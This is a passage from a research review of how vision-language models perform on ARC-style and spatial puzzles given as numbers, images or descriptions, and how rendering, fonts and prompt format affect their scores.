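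Beger and colleagues tested the number code more directly by replacing the digits 0 to 9 with symbols such as `!`, `?` and `&`. They gave GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles and a harder successor set, ARC-AGI-2, twice in each format. With symbols, its score fell from about 79% to 65% on the original puzzles and from about 23% to 15% on the harder ones. They concluded that the model had become too well adapted to the usual code. But the symbols could also be harder to read, because a tokenizer may merge repeated symbols in ways that it doesn't merge digits. The test couldn't distinguish this effect from the loss of a familiar code.

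ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, noticed another sign that models are familiar with the puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning, although its input contained only numbers. The model had presumably learned this colour code from ARC puzzles in its training data.

However, shortcuts can't account for most of the gap. Without Python, o3 still produced both a correct grid and an intended rule for 53% of the ConceptARC puzzles presented as numbers and 3% of those presented as pictures.

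It is harder to rule out that the models had seen the puzzles before. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts as ConceptARC. They reviewed the puzzles by hand and gave them as numbers to eight openly available models. The models averaged 54% on the original puzzles but 31% on the new ones. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 87% to 63%. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new puzzles to be no harder, so they suspect that some models had seen the originals, which have been public since 2023.

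Differences in design may also have contributed. The new counting puzzles show the count as coloured stripes on top of the input grid, while the originals usually show it on its own. Qwen3.5-27B scored 91% on the original counting puzzles and 33% on the new ones, much more than its average drop.

Each new task has ten test grids, so we can check whether a model has a rule that works in general. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%, so solving a single grid is weak evidence that a model has mastered the rule. Three examples may also be too few for some models to learn from. When the team trained a very small model on 24 examples per task instead of three, the share of tasks it solved completely rose from 2% to 58%.

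Mondorf and colleagues also looked at Qwen3.5-27B's internal signals just after it had read the examples. They compared pairs of tasks that used the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, with pairs that used different ones. At the layer where the pattern was clearest, the signals were more alike for the same operation in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. So the signals carry some information about the kind of change even when the grids look different. The researchers didn't test whether the model uses this information to produce its answers.

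Automatic tests can avoid the human judgement needed to grade rules in words. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five frontier models on the original ARC training puzzles and used programs to check the answers. Besides solving the usual puzzle, a model had to do five other things with the rule:

- write it as a program
- tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones
- make a new pair
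- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 points lower than its ordinary accuracy. Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. This also weakens the evidence from stated rules in picture puzzles. When o3 states the right rule and gives the wrong grid, misreading is the most likely cause, but o3 might have misapplied the rule even if it had read the grid correctly.

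## Describing the picture first, then solving

In the ConceptARC experiments, most of the evidence that models misread pictures came from inspecting their answers. A more direct method is to give a model a better reading of the picture and see whether it solves more puzzles. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) tried this with a two-stage test, in which a model first describes each image in words and then solves the task using those descriptions.

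The three sets of visual puzzles were Mini-ARC, Bongard-LOGO and ACRE. Mini-ARC has ARC-style puzzles with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, the model sees two groups of drawings, where the drawings in only one group share a concept, and decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, it sees which combinations of objects make a board light up, then predicts whether a new combination would light the board, would leave it dark, or could do either.

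Wang and colleagues had the model describe each image without seeing the others. In the puzzle where a green shape moves one cell to the right, a model that saw both grids could write that the shape has moved right, which is already the rule. A model that sees one grid at a time can only report that the shape's top cell is in row 2, column 2 of one grid and, separately, in row 2, column 3 of the other. It still has to compare the two descriptions to solve the puzzle.

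The prompts told the model to look for things people notice at once, such as objects, colours and shapes. Every puzzle in a set had the same prompts, so they couldn't hint at a particular rule. When solving the puzzle, the model received the images again with the descriptions.

### Gains from a model's own descriptions and from a better model's

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when the same model did both steps.

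| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |

The gains are similar in size but not equally convincing. On Mini-ARC, where guessing scores almost zero, the score rose from 12 to 30 puzzles out of 149, which is unlikely to be luck. Bongard-LOGO has only two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and an 11-point gain on about 100 tasks is less than twice its standard error if the two runs count as separate samples. ACRE has three possible answers, so if its scores count single predictions, LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, only rose from below chance to about chance.

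Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o write the ACRE descriptions while LLaVA-1.5 still solved the problems. LLaVA's score rose from 34.5% to 82.5%, close to the 93% GPT-4o scored on its own from the images. Only the descriptions had changed, so they must account for the 48-point gain. LLaVA could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had good descriptions of the pictures.

This is the strongest result in the paper, but ACRE is hardly a spatial test. The answer depends on which objects are present, not on where they are or which way they face, and objects are easy to list in words. The swap is therefore weak evidence about whether LLaVA could rotate a shape. A useful further test would have been to have GPT-4o solve the tasks from LLaVA's descriptions. If perception is the bottleneck, GPT-4o should do badly too.

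### Blaming the earliest error

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning to find out where it went wrong. They divided each task into four steps: perceiving the examples, working out the rule, perceiving the test item, and applying the rule to it. If a model made several errors, they counted only the earliest, because a misread example can make every later step fail.

| Puzzles and input | Misread examples | Wrong rule | Misread test item | Misapplied rule | Correct |
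|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images only | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, images only | 25 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 73 |
| ACRE, images only | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| ACRE, own descriptions | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 41 |

With images only, 103 of the 120 errors were perception errors. But the counting rule makes reasoning look better than it is, because a misread puzzle counts as a perception error even if the model would also have reasoned wrongly. For example, a model might misread 80 of 100 puzzles and reason wrongly on half of whatever puzzles it read correctly. It would be scored as making 80 perception errors and 10 reasoning errors, with 10 correct answers. Perception would account for 89% of the errors, but perfect reading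 would still leave half the puzzles unsolved.

On Mini-ARC, the descriptions reduced GPT-4o's perception errors from 39 to 24, but its reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. On Bongard-LOGO, perception errors fell from 32 to 13 and reasoning errors rose from 6 to 14. This is probably because the model read more puzzles correctly but still couldn't solve some of them, so graders counted those failures as reasoning errors. The descriptions probably didn't make its reasoning worse.

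The counts also give a rough estimate of how GPT-4o would do if it never misread a puzzle. With descriptions, the graders found no perception error in 26 of the 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, and GPT-4o solved 13 of those. With images only, it solved 6 of the 11 puzzles without a perception error. So reading every puzzle correctly might raise its score to about half, or less if the puzzles it misread were also harder to solve. Even that may be optimistic, since GPT-4o solved only 14.6% of the ConceptARC puzzles when it received them as numbers. Perception was a large obstacle on these puzzles, but GPT-4o would still have failed many of them without perception errors.

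### Whether the gain must come from perception

Wang and colleagues claim that any gain from a model's own descriptions must come entirely from better perception, because the descriptions don't make the rule easier to find. The descriptions could help in at least two other ways.

One possible explanation for the gain is that the prompts include advice on what to look for. A 5 by 5 grid has 25 cells, and a rule could concern any grouping of them. A model told to think in terms of objects has far fewer rules to consider, even if it could already see every cell. Deciding what counts as an object is arguably part of solving an ARC puzzle. Giving the same advice in the images-only condition would show how much of the gain came from it.

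Writing a description is also a form of step-by-step work, because the model puts into words facts it might otherwise never have used. Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Caption This, Reason That*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. They asked it about the positions of objects, each in one of the four corners of an image. It scored 44% from the images, 73% when its own captions replaced them, and 99% with perfectly accurate captions.

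The model wrote its captions from the same images, so much of the information about position must have survived the vision encoder. Weng and colleagues conclude that the main problem was getting visual information into the reasoning, rather than basic perception or reasoning in language. GPT-4o also improved on Mini-ARC by using its own descriptions, so its encoder must have kept some of the information the task required. Such gains are good evidence that the images-only scores understated what the models could do, but they give little reason to think the models couldn't read the images.

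Weng and colleagues also tried keeping the images alongside the captions, as Wang and colleagues had. The gain on the position questions shrank from 29 points to 10, perhaps because models are less likely to work step by step when they have images. So Wang and colleagues might have seen larger gains without the images.

Even faulty descriptions may help a model solve a puzzle. In *How Far Are We from Intelligent Visual Deductive Reasoning?*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V three handmade puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a grid of patterns. The model's descriptions contained many errors, but adding them raised its score on the medium puzzle from two right answers in ten runs to five. Its score rose from two to three on the hard puzzle and didn't change on the easy one. The samples are too small to prove much, but the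 results fit the idea that the act of describing helps.

*NL-Eye* (2024), a test of everyday inferences from pictures, suggests the opposite. Models did much better with descriptions written by people than with the images. When models wrote the descriptions and GPT-4o reasoned from them, scores were about the same as with the images. The accuracy of the descriptions evidently mattered, as it did in the ACRE swap, because the model-written ones should also have helped if putting the picture into words were enough.

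Both effects are probably real. The Mini-ARC experiment can't separate them, but the swap on ACRE can, because LLaVA did the same reasoning step whichever model wrote the descriptions.

### Newer models answer correctly after faulty descriptions

GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are old models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the frontier models of 2026. The closest substitute is in *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026), a set of visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. For 209 of the puzzles, models had to describe the pictures and then solve the puzzle in the same response. GPT-5.2 judged each description against one that people had checked, and its judgments matched those of human judges 92.8% of the time.

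The strongest models gave wrong answers to about 9 to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly, so accurate reading was not always enough. Their results after faulty descriptions are more surprising. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 | 2 of 16 |
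| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 | 28 of 32 |

GPT-4o almost always failed after a faulty description, as expected if it was reasoning from that description. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the quality of the description made almost no difference. They may have seen more than they wrote down, or worked out the answer before they started writing. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also warn that the judge may have marked some adequate descriptions as faulty. In any case, a newer model's description is an unreliable measure of what it saw in the picture, which weakens any test that uses the description that way.

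The 209 puzzles also leave out the two most spatial categories in VRIQ, figure rotation and three-dimensional visualization. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues couldn't describe those pictures in words without losing important detail or risking giving away the required transformation. Those categories are the closest to SPACE's mental rotation task, and models can do poorly on them. On the abstract versions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.8% on rotation, compared with 93.3% for people, but only 44.8% on three-dimensional visualization, compared with 85.0% for people.

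### The case against separating seeing from reasoning

Gao and colleagues think this difficulty undermines the whole approach. Their position paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is subtitled *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*. They argue that a model that encodes a picture before it starts to reason has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need, and that it tends to lose whatever is hard to put into words. People look again when a question requires it. A two-stage test doesn't let the model look again, so it could make a model with good visual reasoning look incapable.

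They support this with a mathematical argument about two places where the model can lose information. The encoder may miss a detail (an error they call ε_enc), and the model may lose more when it converts the encoder's output into a form its language part can use (ε_proj). They show that the error in the answer is at most *L* × (ε_enc + ε_proj), where *L* measures how sensitive the answer is to errors in the visual information.

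That formula sets a maximum error, so it doesn't prove that a model must fail. Failure is certain only if two pictures with different answers are converted to exactly the same numbers. Gao and colleagues assume that the conversion brings pictures with the same kinds of objects much closer together, but a network can still distinguish numbers that are close, so experiments are needed to determine whether the details are lost.

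Their experiment is the Turing Eye Test, a set of 490 images in four groups:

- words formed by the arrangement of objects in a larger scene
- distorted characters on curved surfaces, like those in tests that websites use to keep out bots
- characters made of coloured dots, as in tests for colour blindness
- several Chinese characters fused into one

Gao and colleagues tested fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o1, and nearly all scored zero in every group. Even when an image counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right, no model averaged more than 0.4%. In one case, Gemini described a picture of a castle, found no writing in it, and gave "castle" as the hidden word. Showing models three solved examples helped little, although Gemini's score on the fused characters rose from 5% to 20% with 32 attempts allowed.

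To find the source of the failures, Gao and colleagues trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the four groups. Training only the vision encoder raised first-attempt scores from zero to between 87% and 94%. Training only the language part, or only the connection between it and the encoder, left scores below 2%. This is strong evidence that the encoder caused the failures and that more reasoning in words would not have helped.

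But the result also counts against the claim that models fail because they perceive first and reason afterwards. The retrained model still encoded each picture only once, yet it solved most of them. Its language part and its connection to the encoder hadn't changed, so they could evidently handle the information once the encoder supplied it. Gao and colleagues reply that the gains didn't carry over to images in other styles, which suggests that the encoder had memorized patterns. That is a good reason to doubt that retraining would work in general, but it doesn't show that a model must re-encode the picture to succeed.

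The test also involves less reasoning than the argument requires. Every answer is a word or a few characters, easy to write down even though the images are hard to describe, and a person who can see it has nothing left to work out. A failure therefore shows that the model couldn't see something, and Wang and colleagues would agree that this is common. To show that splitting the task discards something essential, Gao and colleagues would need problems that a model can solve directly from the picture but not when it has to describe the picture first.

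On a hard handmade puzzle in Zhang, Bai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4V succeeded in two of ten runs from the image alone, four with the image and an accurate description, and one with the description alone. Gao and colleagues would predict this pattern, but differences of one to three runs could easily be due to chance.

How much their objection matters depends on the task. It hardly applies to Mini-ARC, since a list of numbers can completely specify a grid of coloured cells. Gao and colleagues class ARC-style grids as easy to put into words. Coordinates can also express exact positions. For many spatial tasks, the difficulty is more that the model can't measure the layout accurately than that language can't express it. The objection is stronger for photographs and complicated shapes, where nobody knows in advance which measurements the solver will need.

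Models seem to do better on such tasks when they can return to the picture. In VRIQ, OpenAI's o3 scored 40.2% on rotating objects in realistic images without tools, and 91.8% when it could run code to crop, zoom and rotate the images. Gao and colleagues don't regard tools as a real solution, because the model still reasons in text about whatever the tool returns. They want models whose reasoning can direct the encoder itself. The gain of more than 50 points suggests that tools can solve much of the problem. But Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues point out that the code also gave o3 extra computation, so looking again may not explain all of the improvement.

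### Solving ARC without words

A model can also find and apply rules without using language. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each ARC puzzle as a task of turning one image into another. Their network, VARC, has only 18 million parameters and was not trained on text. It solved 54.5% of the puzzles in the first ARC set. Combining its answers with those of a second vision network with 55 million parameters raised the score to 60.4%, about the same as the average person's (60.2%). The best language-model system at the time scored 79.6%.

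VARC's performance depends heavily on information about the picture's layout. Hu and colleagues started with a version that treated the grid as a single row of cells. They then gave it separate row and column positions, let it process small patches containing several colours, and trained it on shifted and enlarged grids. Together these changes added 27.7 points, which supports Gao and colleagues' view that spatial rules are easier to learn in a format that preserves spatial layout.

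VARC's result is weaker evidence about why vision-language models fail. VARC receives the exact colour code of every cell, so it never has to read colours from a picture. It also trains on each new puzzle's examples for about a minute before answering, and it gets two guesses. Its earlier training included about 400,000 example pairs, most of them computer-generated variations on 400 public puzzles. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) reports a best score of 40.0% for the single network without the generated pairs. Even with no training before it saw the test puzzles, the network reached 35.5%, so it could learn many of the rules from a few examples of each, without describing a grid.

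## Changing only how the input is drawn

Switching a puzzle from numbers to a picture changes more than its appearance, because numbers bypass the vision encoder and specify the exact contents of every cell. Researchers can isolate the effect of appearance by showing the same content in two kinds of image, so that both versions go through the encoder.

### The same grid in characters and in squares

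In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) drew fifteen 15-by-15 grids of filled and empty cells in two ways. One image of each grid showed filled cells as `#` and empty cells as dots. The other showed them as black and white squares without gridlines, so neighbouring black squares merged into larger shapes. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to copy out the grids without using code.

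The main score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the cells a model marked as filled that are filled, and recall is the share of the filled cells that it marked. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a grid of 225 cells has four filled cells and a model marks five, three of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 67%. Its accuracy is 98.7%, because it gets 222 cells right, nearly all of them empty.

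| Model | Characters: accuracy | Characters: F1 | Squares: accuracy | Squares: precision | Squares: recall | Squares: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 66.9 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 65.9 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 83.9 | 62.8 | 73.3 | 50.8 | 20.0 | 28.7 |

The F1 scores for squares are close to the score of about 30% that would come from filling the right number of cells in each grid at random. Accuracy makes these results look better than they are. The grids have about 60 filled cells on average, so a completely empty copy would be 73% accurate, which is about as accurate as Gemini's copies and more accurate than those of the other two models.

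The models did extract some information from the sparser grids. On the five sparsest grids, where random placement would score at most 20%, Gemini averaged 68%, ChatGPT 44% and Claude 30%.

Each model made a different kind of error with squares. Claude marked too few cells, about 45 per grid. ChatGPT marked 112 to 133 cells in dense grids that had 78 to 94, and often wrote rows of 16 or 17 characters. Gemini filled the dense grids with repeated L-shapes and crosses unrelated to the image. Gemini also had trouble with characters when more than about a third of the cells were filled, and its F1 on those grids fell to between 11% and 46%.

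F1 gives no credit for near misses, so a copy with every square one column too far to the right could score close to zero even though the pattern was correct. Levental found that Claude often identified roughly the right region but the wrong cells, so its low score is partly due to locating cells imprecisely.

Levental also tried two intermediate drawings on three of the grids. One used the Unicode characters for a black and a white square, which look like squares but are text. The other used plain squares with a small 1 or 0 printed inside each. The table gives F1 for the sparse, medium and dense grids, in that order. The scores for plain squares and characters are approximate.

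| Drawing | Claude Opus 4.6 | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squares | 45, 30, 20 | 44, 30, 30 | 68, 15, 10 |
| Unicode squares | 71, 75, 64 | 72, 69, 77 | 50, 85, 79 |
| Squares with digits | 100, 65, 82 | 60, 52, 48 | 100, 88, 80 |
| Characters | 95, 85, 75 | 95, 85, 75 | 100, 85, 63 |

Printing digits in the squares let Claude and Gemini copy the sparse grid perfectly. The paper's figures show that digits also improved ChatGPT's results over plain squares on all three grids, though by less than the Unicode characters did. The paper's text, however, says that digits made ChatGPT worse than plain squares did.

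Levental concludes that these models behave as if they locate things mainly by recognizing text. Characters also mark every cell, including the empty ones, which could make the cells easier to count, but this probably explains little of their advantage over squares. Gridlines mark every cell too, and adding them to the squares raised Claude's F1 only from 29.6% to 32.6%.

The experiment is small. Each model copied each drawing once, apart from a second Gemini run, which went worse and isn't in the main results. The models ran in their companies' chat interfaces, which may shrink or compress an image before the model receives it. Levental replies that this would affect both drawings equally, but the same compression could damage one more than the other. There are also no human scores. Still, a fall of 34 to 54 points in three models from three companies is too large to attribute to chance.

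### Larger tests with coloured squares

Models can read at least some squares, although *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* might suggest otherwise. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a larger experiment, which gave models square grids in white, red and blue, along with a number for each colour, and asked for the grid as numbers. The companies' models were tested on 300 grids of each size. The table gives the percentage of grids copied perfectly, then the percentage of cells copied correctly. Guessing would get 33% of cells right.

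| Model | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 47.3 / 84.3 | 0 / 35.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 94.3 / 100 | 0 / 64.4 | 0 / 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 69.7 / 99.2 | 0 / 87.8 | 0 / 38.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3 / 99.9 | 0 / 65.6 | 0 / 41.5 | 0 / 33.7 | 0 / 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could read grids of 144 squares almost without error, but not grids of 400. Levental's grids are between these sizes, with 225 cells. *Grid2Matrix* has no version with characters, so it confirms that models misread large grids of squares but doesn't show whether characters would help.

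The scores for the largest grids may be too low. The researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and a 32 by 32 grid has 1,024 numbers and almost as many commas, so the limit may have cut off many answers. GPT-5-mini's score of 0%, far below what guessing would get, suggests that it gave no usable answers at that size.

Models seem to lose track of their position in the grid rather than misread isolated cells. Gemini 3 Pro got 16% of cells wrong on 20 by 20 grids but copied 47.3% of the grids perfectly, which would be practically impossible if its errors were independent. In the grids it failed, it must have got about 30% of the cells wrong. More varied grids can also be easier. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of colours from three to ten, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B went from 70% to 82% of cells correct on 6 by 6 grids, even though guessing became harder. This resembles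 the trouble language models have copying repetitive strings. If the cause is the same, grids with only two colours, like Levental's, should be especially difficult.

The vision encoder is not always at fault. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the encoders of two small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The probes recovered the colour of nearly every cell in 32 by 32 grids, while the models did little better than chance on 12 by 12 grids. The models therefore failed to use colour information that their encoders had captured. But each probe was trained on 8,000 grids to extract the colours, so its success doesn't mean that the language model could extract them as easily.

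Even the exact size of the squares affects how accurately the probe reads a grid. Qwen's encoder divides the 512-pixel image into 32 rows and 32 columns of patches, so each square in a 32 by 32 grid fills exactly one patch. The probe read 96.2% of those grids perfectly, compared with 75.1% of the 20 by 20 grids, where the squares are fewer and larger but their edges cut through patches. A benchmark designer who chose an image size for convenience could unknowingly change how well a model reads the image.

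### Ordinary questions shown as images

A model may also read an image correctly and then put less work into the problem. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested seven models on seven sets of ordinary text questions, including general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Six of the models were open, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-5.2. The researchers presented the questions in five ways:

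- as text
- as an image of the text, with the instructions inside the image
- as an image, with the instructions as text
- as an image, with a request to copy out the text and then answer
- as an image that the model only copied out, followed by a new query with the copied text

The last of these is like a two-stage test, except that the model no longer has the image when it solves the problem. The table shows the percentage of 1,319 school mathematics problems that each model solved. In the last column, the image also contained the sentence "Please think step-by-step."

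| Model | Text | Image | Copied out, then solved | Image asking for steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 40.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 | – |

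Qwen3-VL-8B is the clearest case. Its score fell 63 points when it received the problems as images, although it could read them and do the mathematics, since it solved 94.8% from its own copies of the text. But it wrote much less for images, averaging 32 characters per answer compared with 617 for text. In one problem, a hiker has an hour left to cover the last six miles of a trail. The model worked through the distances and times when given the text and correctly answered 6 miles per hour, but when given the image it wrote only an incorrect final answer, 12.

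Sun and colleagues report that most of the models gave answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter for images than for text, and they conclude that the modality gap arises mainly because models skip reasoning they are capable of when the input is an image. A researcher who saw only Qwen's 30.7% might wrongly conclude that it couldn't do school mathematics, and one who also saw the 93.6% might wrongly conclude that it couldn't read the image.

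The explanation fits Qwen3-VL-8B much better than it fits the other models. Only two of the seven, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, did much worse on the mathematics problems when these were images. InternVL3-8B wrote about as much for images (142 words) as for text (131 words). It may have copied some of those words from the question, but the length gives no sign that it reasoned less. GPT-5.2, the only frontier model in the group, did no worse on the images.

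Models can skip their working with text too. Pixtral solved 3.8% of the problems from text but 73.2% from images that included a request for steps. The instruction to put only the final answer between two markers may be part of the cause, because a model could interpret it as an instruction to write nothing else. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score fell from 94.9% to 4.5% when the instructions moved from the image to the text prompt.

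Sun and colleagues also sorted 5,245 errors by type. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of errors with images and 11.1% with text, as we would expect if models were skipping intermediate steps. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared the same models on the same benchmarks.

They then tried to fix this by having Qwen3-VL-8B solve mathematics problems given as text, keeping the solutions that reached the right answer, and training the model to write those solutions when it received the same problems as images. Its score on images of new problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, although the training left the vision encoder unchanged. This is good evidence that the encoder already supplied what the model needed. However, training only the encoder also raised the score, to 85.3%, so a successful fix doesn't prove which part was at fault.

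In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) blame perception instead. They gave more than 30 models 1,500 questions both as text and as images of text. GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower with images than with text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower. On knowledge questions with no other picture, GPT-5.2 scored 83.2% with text and 70.2% with images. Yet in *Reading, Not Thinking*, GPT-5.2 lost only 1.4 points on the large set of questions from which *VISTA-Bench* drew its own. The same model can therefore have a large gap between text and image scores or almost none, depending on the choice of questions, prompts, settings and rendering.

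### Fonts and resolution

Sun and colleagues drew the questions in four styles: their usual font, the same font with inverted colours, a typewriter-like font and a handwriting font. Changing the style moved a model's score by up to 38 points. The change was statistically significant in 38 of 60 comparisons, and in some of those the score rose. Handwriting was the only style that lowered scores on average.

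Two of the models copied out the handwritten questions well, with 0.9% to 6.1% of words wrong depending on the model and the questions. How well they copied a question also didn't predict whether they answered it correctly. Both results count against the explanation that the handwriting was hard to read, but they don't rule out reading errors as part of the cause. The check covered only 50 questions for each combination of model and questions, and one misread number can make the answer to a mathematics problem wrong.

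Most models tolerated images at half the usual resolution but did much worse below that. Liu and colleagues found that two small models did worst with 9-point text and best at 32 to 48 points. *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) reports that models go from reading a word badly to reading it well over a narrow range of contrast, and that this range differs between models. One model could therefore read a faint drawing well while another reads it badly, even if they were equally good at the task.

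Models sometimes do better with images than with text. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% with the text, 70.9% with images of the papers rendered in a plain style, and 77.3% with images of the original pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that models are used to the original pages from training, but familiarity with the page layout can explain only a small part of the gain, since most of it remained with the plain style.

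### Whether images also suppress spatial reasoning

In principle, the same thing could happen on a spatial test. A model might be able to read a rotated shape well enough and rotate it back, but still guess because pictures prompt it to answer quickly. To show this, researchers would need matching text and image versions of a spatial task, evidence that the model wrote less for the images, and a gain when it wrote more. *Reading, Not Thinking* has all three for mathematics, but its images contain only words, which a model can transcribe exactly, unlike a picture of a folded cube.

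The closest spatial evidence comes from mazes. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) asked models for the shortest path through mazes shown as images. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 with extended reasoning off, 92 with a little reasoning and 96 with more. The images were the same each time, so the encoder must have supplied most of what the model needed, and the low score was due to missing reasoning steps. However, the experiment turned reasoning off directly, so a run with text mazes is still needed to show whether GPT-5.5 reasons less when it gets a picture.

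Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of the same mazes from images with a little reasoning and 29 with more, but 90 when it received them as text grids. More reasoning didn't help with the images because the model was searching a maze it had misread. Raising o3's reasoning effort also didn't improve its score on pictures in the ConceptARC experiments.

More reasoning can even lower a model's score. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step answers on thirteen spatial benchmarks, mostly with realistic scenes. Step-by-step prompting lowered the score of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 62.7% to 59.7%. It made little difference to GPT-5, which scored 69.7% without it and 69.0% with it.

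Kancheti and colleagues then replaced the pictures with plain grey images and added the option "cannot determine". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly but 43% of the time when it reasoned first. They conclude that the written reasoning leads models to invent visual details. So the remedy that worked for images of mathematics problems may not work for spatial scenes.

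Suppressed reasoning is an unlikely explanation for the SPACE results. The multiple-choice prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o did as badly on direction and distance with text maps as with images. Suppressed reasoning could still explain why GPT-4o did much worse on perspective taking with images than with text, because the SPACE paper doesn't report how much the model wrote with each format.

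### Benchmarks drawn in a single style

SPACE, like most benchmarks, drew each image task in one style. A low score on such a test shows that a model fails with that style, but the model might succeed with another.

Current models are still sensitive to how a problem is presented. *ComplexityWorld* (Pan, Li and Tang, 2026) uses a program to turn the same problem, such as finding a route or packing shapes, into different scenes. Scores on equivalent problems differed by up to 38.3 points between scenes. The scenes also differed in their wording and labels, so the drawing may not account for the whole difference. On a separate set of 234 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.2% from images and 93.6% when given the scene's contents as structured text.

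Turning a drawing can change which parts a model misses. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to list the lines in large grid-like networks. In upright images, it missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines but only 0.8% of the vertical ones. Liu then had it read each drawing twice and look at a close-up wherever the two readings disagreed. With two upright readings, 57 of 96 networks were exactly right. When the second reading was of a copy turned on its side, 86 were. A model shown the same image again mostly makes the same mistakes, so running a benchmark several times doesn't show how much the drawing matters.

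Some models handle changes in visual style well. Ten of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes tested different colour schemes, and GPT-5.5 solved all ten once reasoning was enabled. But changing colours is a milder change than replacing characters with squares. *When Vision Meets Graphs* (2026), a survey of research on network diagrams, recommends that benchmarks include both easy and difficult drawings and document how the drawings were made.

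How to combine the scores depends on the claim. To show that a model lacks an ability, a researcher needs evidence that it fails even with the drawing it reads best. But picking the best of many drawings inflates the score by chance. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions, each drawn in ten styles, would get about 32% in its best style, so the researcher should retest that style on new questions.

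It would be especially useful to run SPACE's perspective-taking test with a picture of the character grid from the text version. If GPT-4o did about as well with that picture as with the text, its trouble with SPACE's own images would be in locating the objects drawn in them. If its score fell to chance, images would be causing trouble even when their contents were easy to recognize, and the next step would be to check whether GPT-4o had copied the grid correctly and how much reasoning it had written.

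## Asking models to write down the map they have built

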